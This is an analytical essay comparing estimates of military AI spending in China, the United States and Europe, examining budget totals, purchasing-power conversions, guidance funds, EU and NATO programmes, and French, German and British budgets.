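In 2023 the US senator Dan Sullivan said that China's defence spending was "probably close to about $700 billion", three times the official budget. In April 2024 Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a detailed estimate that added uncounted spending to China's official budget and adjusted for the country's lower prices. By this estimate, according to Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending*, China's 2022 budget had the buying power of $711 billion, against $742 billion for the United States.

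The close match with Sullivan's number is weaker evidence than a match from an independent estimate would be. Business Insider described Eaglen's report as an attempt to work out how the US government might have reached $700 billion. An estimator who knows the target in advance can choose among many reasonable adjustments until the total fits, so the report shows only that such adjustments can produce $700 billion.

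In *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, Fravel and colleagues estimated a much lower total of $471 billion for 2024. They used prices the World Bank collected in 2017. When newer prices came out shortly afterwards, the total rose only slightly, to $474 billion.

They argue that the highest estimates include more kinds of spending for China than for the United States. Estimators add China's armed police, coast guard and veterans' benefits, then compare the total with the Pentagon's budget alone. But the United States also pays for such things outside the Pentagon, including $369 billion for veterans and $104 billion for homeland security in 2024. Counting these raises US spending to between $1.23 trillion and $1.32 trillion. China's $471 billion is 36 to 38 per cent of that amount.

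Fravel and colleagues also object that some high estimates convert most of the budget at a single PPP rate for the whole economy. This assumes that the price difference between China and the United States is the same for missiles as for haircuts. They instead divided the official budget into three parts, using the shares that China reported to the United Nations for 2020, and converted each part at its own rate.

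| Part of the official 2024 budget | Yuan | At the market rate | At a PPP rate for that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 494.3 billion | $68.7 billion | $146.5 billion |
| Operations and training | 554.4 billion | $77.0 billion | $107.8 billion |
| Equipment | 621.2 billion | $86.3 billion | $66.6 billion |

The adjustment more than doubles the value of personnel spending but cuts the value of equipment spending by almost a quarter. In every World Bank survey since 2005, machinery and equipment has cost more in China than the market exchange rate would suggest. Fravel and colleagues attribute this to tariffs, sanctions, delivery costs and the expense of learning to use foreign technology. They expect the same problem in AI, where China depends on imported chips.

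Fravel and colleagues think some estimates overstate Chinese spending even on personnel. In an influential 2019 study, the economist Peter Robertson calculated a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for military labour. Fravel and colleagues compared actual pay and found that a junior sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month in China and $2,730 in the United States, a rate of 2.7. Using this rate instead of Robertson's reduces the dollar value of Chinese military pay by more than half. Robertson has since lowered his original estimates, but the revisions received less attention.

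The equipment rate is the most doubtful part of Fravel and colleagues' own calculation. The World Bank's category covers goods such as engines, machine tools, computers and motor vehicles, which are not much like a destroyer. China is the world's largest commercial shipbuilder and may well build warships more cheaply than the United States.

Fravel and colleagues accept that the market rate would be a reasonable alternative for equipment, but using it would raise their total only to about $491 billion. Converting their entire 2.396 trillion yuan at the economy-wide rate of 4.18 yuan to the dollar would give only about $573 billion. To reach $700 billion, an estimator has to find much more spending outside the budget or assume much cheaper labour.

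They also point out that China has fewer modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect from a country spending $700 billion a year. This is a useful check but not decisive, because fleets are built up over decades. A country that raised its spending only recently would still have a smaller fleet than a rival that had spent heavily since the Cold War.

Overall, Fravel and colleagues have the better case. They publish each rate and each budget item, so a critic can change an assumption and see how much the total changes. The personnel rate affects the total most. Converting all personnel spending in the official budget at Robertson's original rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar would by itself raise their total to nearly $740 billion. But the actual pay that Fravel and colleagues compared doesn't support a rate that low.

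### The same AI share under different totals

If equipment makes up 37.2 per cent of each total, the share China reported for 2020, and AI makes up 1.9 per cent of equipment spending, as CSET assumed, then the choice of total changes the AI estimate threefold.

| Source of the total | Total | Equipment at 37.2% | AI at 1.9% of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget, 2024 | $231 billion | $86 billion | $1.6 billion |
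| Pentagon, low end, 2024 | $304 billion | $113 billion | $2.1 billion |
| SIPRI, 2024 | $313.7 billion | $117 billion | $2.2 billion |
| IISS, 2024 | $325 billion | $121 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Pentagon, high end, 2024 | $377 billion | $140 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Fravel and colleagues, 2024, at PPP | $471 billion | $175 billion | $3.3 billion |
| AEI, 2022, adjusted for buying power | $711 billion | $264 billion | $5.0 billion |

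The official 2024 budget yields an estimate of $1.6 billion, the same as CSET's estimate from the 2021 budget. The budget had grown, but CSET used the 2017 equipment share of 41 per cent, and CSIS reports that the share had fallen to 36.6 per cent by 2022.

The larger estimates in the table are probably too high, because much of the money that estimators add to the official budget goes to police, pensions and benefits rather than equipment. Fravel and colleagues put equipment spending in the official budget at $66.6 billion at PPP or $86.3 billion at the market rate. A 1.9 per cent share of that is $1.3 billion or $1.6 billion, not $3.3 billion. Their total for defence spending is twice the official one, but that does not justify doubling the estimate for AI purchases.

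R&D is the most important omission for AI. Fravel and colleagues estimate R&D spending of 250.5 billion yuan for 2024. If AI's share was Acharya and Arnold's 1 to 10 per cent, it received between $0.35 billion and $3.5 billion. Adding the $1.6 billion for equipment gives a total of roughly $2 billion to $5 billion.

This calculation at least combines research and purchases from the same year, but both AI shares come from 2020 or earlier and may be badly out of date. Acharya and Arnold found that the National Natural Science Foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, well before the recent boom in language models.

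### Guidance funds

The largest sums that commentators cite for Chinese AI often come from government guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. A central or local government body puts in a small amount of money and seeks much more from private investors, large companies and state-owned enterprises. The fund then buys stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had announced more than a thousand such funds, with combined fundraising targets of more than $1.7 trillion. Investors had committed only about $584 billion of that.

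Acharya and Arnold estimated how much of this money could have reached AI businesses in 2018. They started with 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI, strategic technologies or emerging technologies.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced targets of the 48 funds | $628 billion |
| Money raised, at no more than a third of the targets | $209 billion |
| Money invested in one year, at 20% of the money raised | About $40 billion |
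| Money invested in AI businesses | $2 billion to $8 billion |

So at most about 1.3 per cent of the announced money went to AI in that year, and Acharya and Arnold suspected that the real amount was smaller. They took the 20 per cent from a national computer chip fund that invested unusually fast, whereas most guidance funds plan to spend their money over up to ten years. They also assumed that the funds were about twice as focused on AI as the civilian research programmes.

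The funds' announced targets are high partly because governments assume private investors will multiply the public contribution several times. One fund in Hubei province aimed to attract a trillion yuan, about a third of the province's annual economic output. But private investors often do not contribute. The money the funds do raise often goes to established companies or industrial parks, because fund managers have little to gain from backing risky start-ups.

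The government's direct spending on AI research could be far smaller than the fund announcements suggest. In October 2018 China invited proposals for a national AI "megaproject", one of a few programmes for technologies it considers strategically important. It offered 870 million yuan ($126 million) for up to 39 projects.

The $2 billion to $8 billion is investment in companies, most of which presumably sell to civilian customers, so even this figure is not an estimate of military spending. The companies spend only part of the money on research, and some of it comes from private investors rather than the state. Acharya and Arnold therefore left the investment out of their R&D estimate.

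### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. Many organisations carry it out, and it has no single budget that an analyst could add to the total. Companies receive money from sources including PLA contracts, guidance fund investments and research grants, and they also spend their own.

Adding all of these together would count some spending twice and include a lot that isn't military. In an invented example, a guidance fund invests $10 million in a company that makes image-recognition software. The company spends $6 million developing a product, then sells $20 million of it to factories and $1 million to the PLA. The PLA has spent $1 million on AI, but an analyst who counted the investment, the development costs and the military contract as fusion spending would record $17 million.

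Some of the money belongs in a military total. The Pentagon notes that companies working on military R&D receive investments and subsidies that the official defence budget leaves out, and says the PLA can probably pass more of its research costs to private firms through military-civil fusion. Fravel and colleagues treat subsidies to the arms industry as negligible because state enterprises are now generally profitable. But the Pentagon says state-owned defence companies have struggled with profitability, so subsidies could well be larger than Fravel and colleagues assume.

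Most of the private AI suppliers in *Harnessed Lightning* had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital, so their hidden costs can't be very large. The technology giants have far larger development costs, but so do the American companies whose models the Pentagon uses.

The China Defense Spending Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2023, would have required official estimates to count military-civil fusion spending for China but not for the United States. It also asked for defence-related spending by Chinese state-owned companies but not for equivalent spending by American industry. Fravel and colleagues object that both countries have spending of this kind. For AI, counting it for both countries could easily favour the United States because American investors put so much money into technology companies. Acharya and Arnold expected this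 result for venture capital.

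## European spending pieced together from programmes and national budgets

Neither the EU nor NATO publishes a total for European military AI spending. AI, together with quantum computing, cyber and electronic warfare, is one of the seven areas in which EU governments want stronger forces, according to Oxford Analytica's *Since the Russian invasion of Ukraine*. But these governments keep no shared account of what they spend on AI, so an estimator has to add up EU grants, NATO funds and national budgets.

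European spending has to be pieced together partly because national governments run the armed forces. The law firm CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026) explains that defence remains closely tied to the powers of the member states. The EU can pay for joint research, but national ministries buy most of the equipment and software. Each ministry decides what counts as AI, and few give it a separate budget line.

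"Europe" can also mean different groups of countries. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong to the EU but not to NATO, while the United Kingdom, Norway and Turkey belong to NATO but not to the EU. An EU total therefore omits Britain, one of the continent's largest military spenders. EU programmes aren't limited to member countries, since Norwegian companies can receive grants from the EU's defence research fund.

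The European Defence Agency collects spending data from the 27 EU defence ministries, the nearest thing to a joint account. It divides the spending into personnel, equipment, R&D and other categories, but not by technology. EU countries expected their defence R&D spending to rise from €17 billion in 2025 to €20 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure includes about €6.5 billion for research and technology (R&T), the part of R&D that later products build on. Some of the R&D spending, including R&T, could be for AI, as could some of the equipment spending.

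Even these broad totals are incomplete. Some countries count the R&D for a major weapon as part of the cost of buying it. Several of the largest spenders supplied no R&T data, so the €6.5 billion is probably too low. Only nine countries reported their joint R&T spending. The agency also notes that research for civilian use sometimes turns out to have military value, as has happened with AI, and ministries then have to reclassify it. Civilian EU programmes such as Horizon Europe can pay for AI that armed forces later use, but defence figures usually exclude that money.

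### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for defence R&D that companies and institutes from several countries do jointly. It has nearly €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €1 billion a year, according to the European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025). The Commission, which runs the fund, says €191 million has gone to biotechnology since 2021, and close to €1 billion to drones and defences against them, including money from an earlier programme. It gives no sum for AI, although AI comes first in its list of technologies.

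One way to estimate the AI share of the European Defence Fund is to count only projects that are mainly about AI. Four such projects together won €25.57 million in the fund's 2021 calls, according to Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*. They covered satellite imagery, cyber defence, language software and improvements to military AI in general. Fiott (2026), of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, puts the fund's total investment that year at €1.2 billion, so AI's share by this count was about 2 per cent.

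That count misses AI in projects that are mainly about something else. For example, CMS describes the LODESTAR II project, which combines an augmented-reality display, a weapon sight and an AI processor that a soldier wears. An estimator could count the processor alone or the whole kit.

The other way is to add up whole categories of projects. Fiott's breakdown for 2025 has no category for AI, but AI probably plays a large part in at least some of these four:

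| Category | EU funding, 2025 call |
|---|---|
| Cyber | €54 million |
| Disruptive technologies | €46 million |
| Information superiority | €39 million |
| Digital transformation | €27 million |
| Total | €166 million |

The total is about 16 per cent of the year's €1.07 billion. It includes work that isn't AI, because "disruptive technologies" also covers subjects such as over-the-horizon radar. But it leaves out any AI in the €59 million for sensors or the €191 million for ground combat.

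Funding for each category also varies a lot from year to year. Information superiority, which means collecting and using information faster than an opponent, received €328.1 million between 2021 and 2024, according to Fiott (2025). That is an average of €82 million a year, more than twice the 2025 amount. The Commission expected this area to receive more than 10 per cent of the fund's budget, but it received about 7 per cent of the money over the first five calls. Reaching 10 per cent of the full €7.3 billion would take another €363 million from the last two calls. The Commission may also count more projects under this heading than Fiott does.

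AI spending in the 2026 programme is also hard to separate out. Half of the programme's €1 billion is for major military equipment, including a battle tank and a missile interceptor, according to the European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025). Another quarter is shared among several technologies, including AI. AI is also part of a contest to improve software that helps troops understand what is happening around them. The Commission does not give a separate amount for AI's share of that quarter or for the contest.

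Totals for the fund depend on whether they count money budgeted, committed or paid. Its budget is nearly €7.3 billion, of which the Commission had committed almost €6.5 billion by December 2025. The first five calls account for €5.2 billion. Payments come later. To estimate annual spending on the fund's research projects, the European Defence Agency assumes that each receives 55 per cent of its budget at the start, 10 per cent at the end and the rest in between. CMS reports that the Commission began signing agreements for the 2024 call only in December 2025, so little of that money can have reached companies before 2026.

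The total for 2025 is uncertain. EUbusiness' *EU spends 1.07 bn on 57 defence projects* lists €675 million for 32 development projects and €332 million for 25 research projects, a total of €1.007 billion. The European Defence Agency gives €605 million for development and €460 million for research, a total of €1.065 billion. The agency was describing the call for proposals, so the €1.07 billion in the headline is probably what the EU offered rather than what it awarded.

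### AGILE and the next long-term budget

The EU has also created a smaller and faster scheme, the Programme for Agile and Rapid Defence Innovation (AGILE). The Commission proposed it in March 2026, and national ministers adopted it on 12 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026). It has €115 million for small and medium-sized companies. According to Eunews' *Defence* (2026), it is expected to support 20 to 30 projects in AI, quantum technology and drones, with a call for proposals in early 2027.

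The €115 million covers one year, from 1 January to 31 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)*. Nobody can know the AI share until the Commission chooses the projects. If the three technologies received equal amounts, AI would get about €38 million.

AGILE is more generous than the EDF in some ways. Under the Commission's proposal, a single company could apply without forming an international group, and the EU could pay all of a project's eligible costs (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, *AI, drones, quantum*). Companies could also claim back the cost of work they had already done, so part of a 2027 grant might pay for AI development from an earlier year.

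Adding up every EU defence scheme would count some money twice. Heinz and Batista Cabanas list €1.5 billion for the EU Defence Innovation Scheme alongside the EDF's €7.3 billion, but the Commission describes the scheme as part of the fund. They also list the €150 billion of Security Action for Europe (SAFE) loans. Governments that borrow this money will spend it through their own defence purchases, so an estimate that already includes those purchases should exclude the loans.

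In July 2025 the Commission proposed spending €131 billion on defence, security and space in the next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. That averages nearly €19 billion a year, many times what the EDF spends now. But the sum includes satellites and other civilian space projects, and the European Defence Agency notes that future funding levels still depend on political decisions, so it is too early to derive an AI figure from the proposal.

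### NATO's accelerator and fund

NATO supports new military technology through two organisations. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps start-ups develop and test products, and initially gives each company it selects about €100,000. The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund to which 24 NATO members, not including the United States, have committed €1 billion over 15 years, an average of about €67 million a year.

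Both organisations also support technologies other than AI, including energy and space systems, so neither sum is an AI budget. The NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in companies and may later sell them at a profit, so its investments are a different kind of spending from an army's purchase of software. Because the fund's money comes from member governments, an estimator who adds it to national totals may count the same contribution twice.

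### France's nearly €2 billion

France has the clearest national figure. It plans to spend nearly €2 billion on military "AI and data" between 2024 and 2030, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, on the 2026 budget. That is an average of about €286 million a year. The total includes €0.6 billion that the government added in 2024 for secure AI computers, a supercomputer to train large models, the running costs of the ministry's AI agency, and projects that test AI in particular jobs.

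The plan covers AI for weapons and sensors, for intelligence and command, and for office work such as personnel and finance. The ministry was testing more than 400 uses. A supporter of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale complained that the €2 billion covers a very wide range of applications without reserving money for any of them. The amendment would have set aside €500 million of that sum for command AI between 2026 and 2030, so adding the two figures would count the €500 million twice.

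"AI and data" may also include databases and networks that would be useful without AI. But some French AI spending may be outside the €2 billion, in the budgets for particular weapons. The Assemblée nationale expects future weapons programmes to depend on AI, including the Future Combat Air System, which would combine a planned fighter aircraft with accompanying drones.

Sums for single projects raise the question of stage again. French budgets distinguish commitments, which let the ministry sign contracts that may run for years, from payments, which are what it expects to pay in the year. Pendragon, a project to supply the AI for a ground unit of robots by 2027, has €45 million in commitments and €35 million in payments. The difference is much greater for drones:

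| 2026 budget proposal | Commitments | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones and loitering munitions | €586.5 million | €158.5 million |
| Defences against drones | €532 million | €105 million |

A count of annual spending should use the payments, but even these are for autonomy in a broad sense, not for AI. The same budget included €187 million in payments for Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone, more than for all the small drones combined. A search for "drone" would find both sums, but neither shows how much the software cost.

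Changes in the accounts can also look like changes in spending. Artemis IA, a system for analysing large amounts of military data, received €37 million in 2024 from the budget programme for equipment. From 2026 it belongs to a different programme, so anyone following only the equipment budget would see its funding disappear. The ministry also planned to do more AI work within its budget for research on information and intelligence, even though that budget fell by 7 per cent to €116.8 million.

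The €2 billion figure predates France's latest increase in defence spending. The French Parliament's *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) raised planned defence payments for 2024 to 2030 from €400 billion to €436 billion, with all of the extra money falling between 2026 and 2030. The law's spending table gives only one total per year for all defence spending, so it doesn't show how much of the increase might go to AI.

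The draft budget for 2027 is not much more specific. According to Boursorama's *Budget 2027 : la défense tricolore devrait échapper aux tirs de Bercy*, it mentions extra orders in areas including AI, but the article gives no amount for AI. Payments for military equipment would rise by 18 per cent, to €26.95 billion, while commitments would fall by 16 per cent, to €39.6 billion. A politician could therefore cite the same budget to argue that France was buying more or that it was buying less. The increase also depended on parliament. According to Boursorama's *Programmes d'armement "bloqués"* (2026), the defence minister warned that without a new budget by the end of the year, defence would get €6.5 billion less than planned.

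The €655 million for AI that the French prime minister promised in June 2026 also does not belong in a military count. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, presents it as a promise for AI in general and could not clearly find it in the 2027 budget.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

For Germany, contract prices are easier to find than an overall AI budget. The armed forces had more than €108 billion to spend in 2026, according to Briefly's *Germany*, a news summary. They were ordering several thousand loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and then crash into it) from the start-ups Helsing and Stark Defence. Each company's orders could be worth up to €300 million.

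The combined €600 million is a maximum that could cover several years, and it pays for explosives, motors and airframes as well as any AI. The German broadcaster DW describes another purchase, Uranos, which uses AI to help process reconnaissance data. Uranos is closer to AI in the narrow sense, but a search for contracts with "drone" in the name would miss it.

The British government has announced large sums for programmes that use AI, but the money also covers other things. In 2025 it promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network that is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. As with the similar American CJADC2 effort, anyone estimating AI spending has to decide how much ordinary command-and-control software to count. The government also set aside £400 million a year for UK Defence Innovation, which supports many kinds of new military technology.

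Britain's £400 million for innovation is an annual sum, while the £1 billion for its targeting network covers several years. Their total, £1.4 billion, would not measure a single year's spending or spending on AI. Some of the innovation money could also support the targeting network, in which case the total would count it twice.

### Why private investment should stay out

Military spending on defence start-ups includes only what a defence ministry pays for their products. It excludes the money investors put into them, just as it excludes investments by China's guidance funds. Adding the investors' money would count some of the development cost twice, because a company tries to recover that cost through its prices.

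Company valuations are even less suitable. OODA Loop's *Spy cockroaches and AI robots* reports that Helsing reached a valuation of $12 billion in a funding round. That figure is the value of the whole company at the share price investors paid, not the amount they invested. It is about 33 times the most Germany could pay Helsing under the drone order.

Public investment in private companies is harder to count. The French defence ministry has increased its commitment to the Defence Innovation Fund, which invests in companies with civilian and military products, to €200 million. The 2026 budget includes €20 million for the fund. An estimator could reasonably count the €20 million as public support for defence technology if they list it separately from purchases and exclude the private investors' share. But not all of these companies work on AI, so only part of the sum would belong in an AI total.

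### A rough floor for Europe

These figures are enough for a rough calculation, though not for a European total. Dividing the French plan by its seven years gives €286 million a year. The EDF holds a call every year, so its grants can be treated as an annual amount, although companies receive the money over several years.

The main risk of double counting comes from the European Defence Fund's development projects, because member states must pay part of the cost. For example, an AI system for reading satellite images might cost €50 million, with the EU paying €30 million, France €12 million from its AI budget, and Germany €8 million. An analyst who adds the full €50 million to the French AI budget counts France's €12 million twice. Adding only the EU's €30 million avoids this, and Germany's €8 million belongs in the figure for German spending.

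Under this rule, the table counts only EU grants. The narrow count includes the four AI projects from 2021, and the wider count includes all four digital and technology categories from 2025, plus all of AGILE.

| Source of money | Period | Narrow count | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, AI and data | Average for 2024 to 2030 | €286 million | €286 million |
| European Defence Fund | 2021 call (narrow), 2025 call (wider) | €26 million | €166 million |
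| AGILE | 2027 | Not counted | €115 million |
| Total per year | | €312 million | €567 million |

If France also recorded EU grants for AI as its own spending, the narrow total could still count some money twice. In the worst case, the French figure would already include the whole €26 million, and the total would be €286 million. The range is therefore roughly €0.3 billion to €0.6 billion a year.

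Including Britain would add nearly €0.6 billion a year if its government spent the £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web evenly over two years. That would bring the wider count to about €1.1 billion. Adding France's €158.5 million for small drones and the full €600 million for Germany's loitering munitions would raise it to about €1.9 billion, but that total would combine AI, command systems and drones, and would treat a contract ceiling as a year's payments.

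The lower figures are probably well below what Europe spends, because they leave out nearly every country. France accounts for more than 90 per cent of the narrow count, which includes nothing for Germany, Italy or Poland. But the figures are not a strict minimum, because the French sum is planned spending rather than recorded payments, and some of it may be for ordinary data systems. Averaging it over seven years could also overstate spending in the early years. The EU grants come from different years, and any single call for proposals may be unusual.

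Applying France's AI share of defence spending to the whole EU gives a rough idea of how much is missing from the total pieced together from programmes and national budgets. France's AI plan is about 0.46 per cent of its updated defence budget for the same seven years. If all EU countries had devoted that share of their 2025 defence spending to AI, they would have spent about €1.9 billion. France may be a poor model for the others, because it has a dedicated military AI agency and its own supercomputer, and smaller countries may buy AI products from abroad instead.

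The other calculation applies the EDF's shares to national R&D. Assuming AI received 2 to 16 per cent of the €17 billion that EU countries spent, this gives about €0.3 billion to €2.7 billion. The weakness is that national ministries may choose very different projects from the EU, which wants to encourage cooperation between countries and support small companies.

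## Whether the figures can be compared

In 2021 CSET put China's military AI spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year and judged it "likely on par" with that of the United States. CSET's Chinese contracts include drones and other autonomous systems, so the comparable American figure is the $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion it cited for AI plus the $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, a total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Within these ranges, China could have spent anywhere from a third as much as the United States to slightly more.

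The American sums that CSET describes as spending in 2020 are requests, apparently for two different years. The lower sums match the Pentagon's FY2021 request, which Konaev and colleagues give as $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. The upper sums are close to what Peltier's classifier found in the FY2020 R&D request. Using FY2021 for both hardly changes the result, because Peltier's AI and autonomy totals for that year also add up to about $4.8 billion.

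A more important difference is that Peltier counted only R&D, whereas CSET's $1.6 billion is an estimate of equipment purchases. The estimate for Chinese research spending is the older range of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for 2018. China would match the United States on research only if its true spending was near the top of that range and American spending was near the bottom of the American range.

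Konaev and colleagues' data suggest that American spending was not near the bottom. Their narrowest count for FY2018 to FY2020 found $15.5 billion for autonomy research and $5.9 billion for AI research, with about $4.0 billion counted in both. Counting the overlap once gives a total of $17.4 billion, or $5.8 billion a year, for early-stage research alone. CSET's analysts removed about a third of their Chinese matches by hand, and a similar check would presumably lower the American total too.

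The top of the Chinese range has also become harder to defend. IDA, a research organisation that works for the US government, examined some of the same civilian programmes that Acharya and Arnold had used to estimate AI's share of Chinese research. It put AI's share of the National Key R&D Programmes at 0.7 per cent, compared with their 3 to 13 per cent. Applying 0.7 per cent to the spending they counted as possible defence research gives about $0.2 billion instead of $2.7 billion. IDA concluded that nobody could credibly estimate even China's total civilian spending on AI research, although it had examined some of the country's most transparent funding.

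The claim that spending was "on par" therefore has little support. Both countries may have spent low billions of dollars a year on AI and autonomy around 2020, and the United States probably spent more. The evidence was weak enough to allow other readings. In 2019 MIT Technology Review took Acharya and Arnold's results to mean that the United States could be outspending China on defence AI.

### Thirty-seven to one

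It is easy to make the opposite error by dividing the FY2027 request's $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 by CSET's $1.6 billion, which gives a ratio of about 37 to 1. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* repeats the $58.5 billion figure, and Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* was still citing the $1.6 billion figure in December 2026.

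The ratio compares a US request for FY2027 with an extrapolation from Chinese contracts six years older. Most of the American money is for data centres, would last several years and depended on a bill that Congress had not passed by early December 2026. CSET's search of Chinese contracts would have missed most data centres, because none of its 14 keywords refers to servers or computing.

Keeping the $1.6 billion and changing only the American figure gives very different ratios:

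- 70 to 1 with autonomous and remotely operated systems added ($112.5 billion)
- 37 to 1 with the Pentagon's total for AI and CJADC2 ($58.5 billion)
- 14 to 1 with the AI Arsenal spread over five years ($21.7 billion)
- 8 to 1 without the AI Arsenal ($12.5 billion)
- 6 to 1 with only AI research and integration ($9.0 billion)

The highest ratio compares the figures with the most similar definitions, since the Chinese figure also includes drones. Correcting one mismatch can therefore make a comparison worse if the others remain.

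The choice of year matters just as much. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the AI infrastructure line had no funding in FY2025 or FY2026. The same comparison made a year earlier would have included no money for it.

### The figures side by side

| Figure | Year | Stage of money | What it counts | Method | Likely error |
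|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: $58.5 billion | FY2027 | Requested, mostly for several years | AI, data centres and CJADC2 | Pentagon's own total | Too high for one year of AI |
| US: $9.0 billion | FY2027 | Requested | AI research and integration | Two items from the Pentagon's list | Unclear: omits data centres but may include whole weapons |
| US: $20.9 billion | FY2025 | Requested | Programmes that use AI even in part | Deltek's keyword search | Too high |
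| US: $1.8 billion | FY2025 | Requested | What the Pentagon labelled as AI | Official figure | Too low |
| US: $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion | FY2020 and FY2021 | Requested | AI and autonomy | Official figures and Peltier's classifier | Unclear: omits most purchases but has false matches |
| China: $1.6 billion | 2020 contracts, 2021 budget | Extrapolated from awards | AI and autonomy | AI share of contracts applied to the equipment budget | Could be either |
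| China: $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion | 2018 | Inferred from public spending | Defence AI research | Civilian AI share applied to unexplained science money | Upper end probably too high |
| China: $0.37 billion a year | 2023 and 2024 | Awarded | AI in a broad sense | Prices in public notices, scaled up for missing ones | Too low for the whole PLA |
| China: $2 billion to $5 billion | 2024 | Extrapolated | AI and autonomy, research and purchases | Older AI shares applied to newer totals | Could be either |
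| Europe: €0.3 billion to €0.6 billion a year | 2021 to 2030 | Planned and awarded | AI, data and some other digital technology | French plan plus EU programmes | Too low |
| EU: €1.9 billion | 2025 | Extrapolated from spending | AI and data | France's AI share applied to all EU defence spending | Could be either |

No Chinese figure in the table has the same year, stage and definition as an American or European one.

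### Matching the year, stage and definition

Public contracts from 2023 onwards are the closest match in year and stage of spending. Brookings researchers found that US agencies committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, or about $2.9 billion a year. The PLA's public AI awards averaged roughly $0.37 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, so the American figure is about eight times as large.

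The definitions still differ. The American count includes civilian agencies, which inflates it, but covers only contracts that mention AI by name. CSET's Chinese collection also includes data processing and virtual reality. The PLA also chooses which contracts to publish, so the eightfold gap may reflect differences in openness as much as in spending.

Estimates of total spending avoid that problem but are far less precise. The estimate for China in 2024 is $2 billion to $5 billion. The closest estimates for the United States cover FY2025, which began in October 2024, and range from $1.8 billion to $20.9 billion. At the extremes of these ranges, China could have spent nearly three times as much as the United States, or the United States more than ten times as much as China.

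The first of those extremes is less likely. Even the Pentagon's comptroller suggested that the $1.8 billion was incomplete, and the $5 billion estimate assumes the highest AI share that Acharya and Arnold thought plausible for Chinese research. The Chinese estimate also includes drones, which the American figures count only in part. The United States probably spent more, but these sources can't show how much more.

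Spending on autonomy is difficult to add to the American figures for these years. The $1.8 billion for FY2025 covers only AI, and for FY2026 the Pentagon reported a figure of $13.4 billion for autonomy but no total for AI.

Excluding multi-year mandatory money, the US request for FY2027 includes about $27.3 billion for AI and autonomous systems, roughly 5 to 14 times the Chinese estimate for 2024. But the US figure is only a request, and Chinese spending may have risen a lot in the three years between. If it had doubled, the ratio would be half as large.

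For Europe, shares of the defence budget are easier to compare than sums because they require no currency conversion. France plans to spend about 0.46 per cent of its defence budget on AI and data. CSET's estimate of $1.6 billion was about 0.8 per cent of China's official budget. The American share for FY2025 was 0.2 per cent by the Pentagon's count and 2.4 per cent by Deltek's. France's share is therefore either more than twice the American one or about a fifth of it, depending on which count is used. Shares show only how much priority a country gives to AI, so a small country could rank first while buying very little.

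### Converting yuan into comparable dollars

Adjusting for prices can raise or lower the Chinese figures. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel and colleagues report three exchange rates for 2017. The market rate was 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The purchasing power parity rate was 4.2 for the whole economy but 9.3 for machinery and equipment. Chinese purchases worth $1.6 billion at the market rate are therefore worth $2.6 billion at the economy-wide rate, or $1.2 billion at the equipment rate.

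The equipment rate is probably more accurate for advanced chips, and the economy-wide rate for salaries. Fravel and colleagues add that developing AI at home can cost China more than buying a comparable foreign product, because China also has to pay for failed projects, specialist training and new supply chains.

To refine the adjustment, an estimator would need to know how much of the money went on chips and how much on salaries. CSET's contract prices do not separate labour from equipment, and neither of these PPP rates is specific to AI, so any refinement would involve guessing.

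PPP also works only for similar products. Fravel and colleagues note that a T-shirt is much the same in both countries, but a fighter aircraft or a trained soldier may not be. AI software may differ too. If two armed forces each bought a program for recognising ships, and one program failed in fog, no exchange rate would correct for the difference.

A new estimate avoids exchange rates by pricing the equipment itself. According to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, put the PLA's equipment spending in 2024 at $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's. Jackie Deal, the group's founder, said the study estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems.

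That is a reasonable way to value what the PLA received, but it doesn't show what the PLA paid. The result is more than twice the $66.6 billion that Fravel and colleagues calculated for equipment in China's official 2024 budget. Applying CSET's 1.9 per cent to the new total would raise the AI estimate from $1.6 billion to $3.0 billion without any new evidence about AI.

The size of the totals matters less if an analyst treats both countries the same way. 19FortyFive found that the *Texas National Security Review* estimates were higher than SIPRI's by 30 per cent for the United States and 38 per cent for China, so the ratio between the two countries changes by only about 6 per cent. Nobody has yet applied a single method to military AI in both countries, which is hard to do because China does not publish programme descriptions.

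### If all AI is military AI

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. The Next Web's *Why China’s ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) argues that all AI is military AI, because the technology behind Alibaba's fashion recommendations could also help to guide missiles. It likens AI to electricity, a scientific advance that anyone can use, rather than to a particular product such as a tank. On this view, it matters little which budget paid for the research, and China's total AI spending is more important than the military part.

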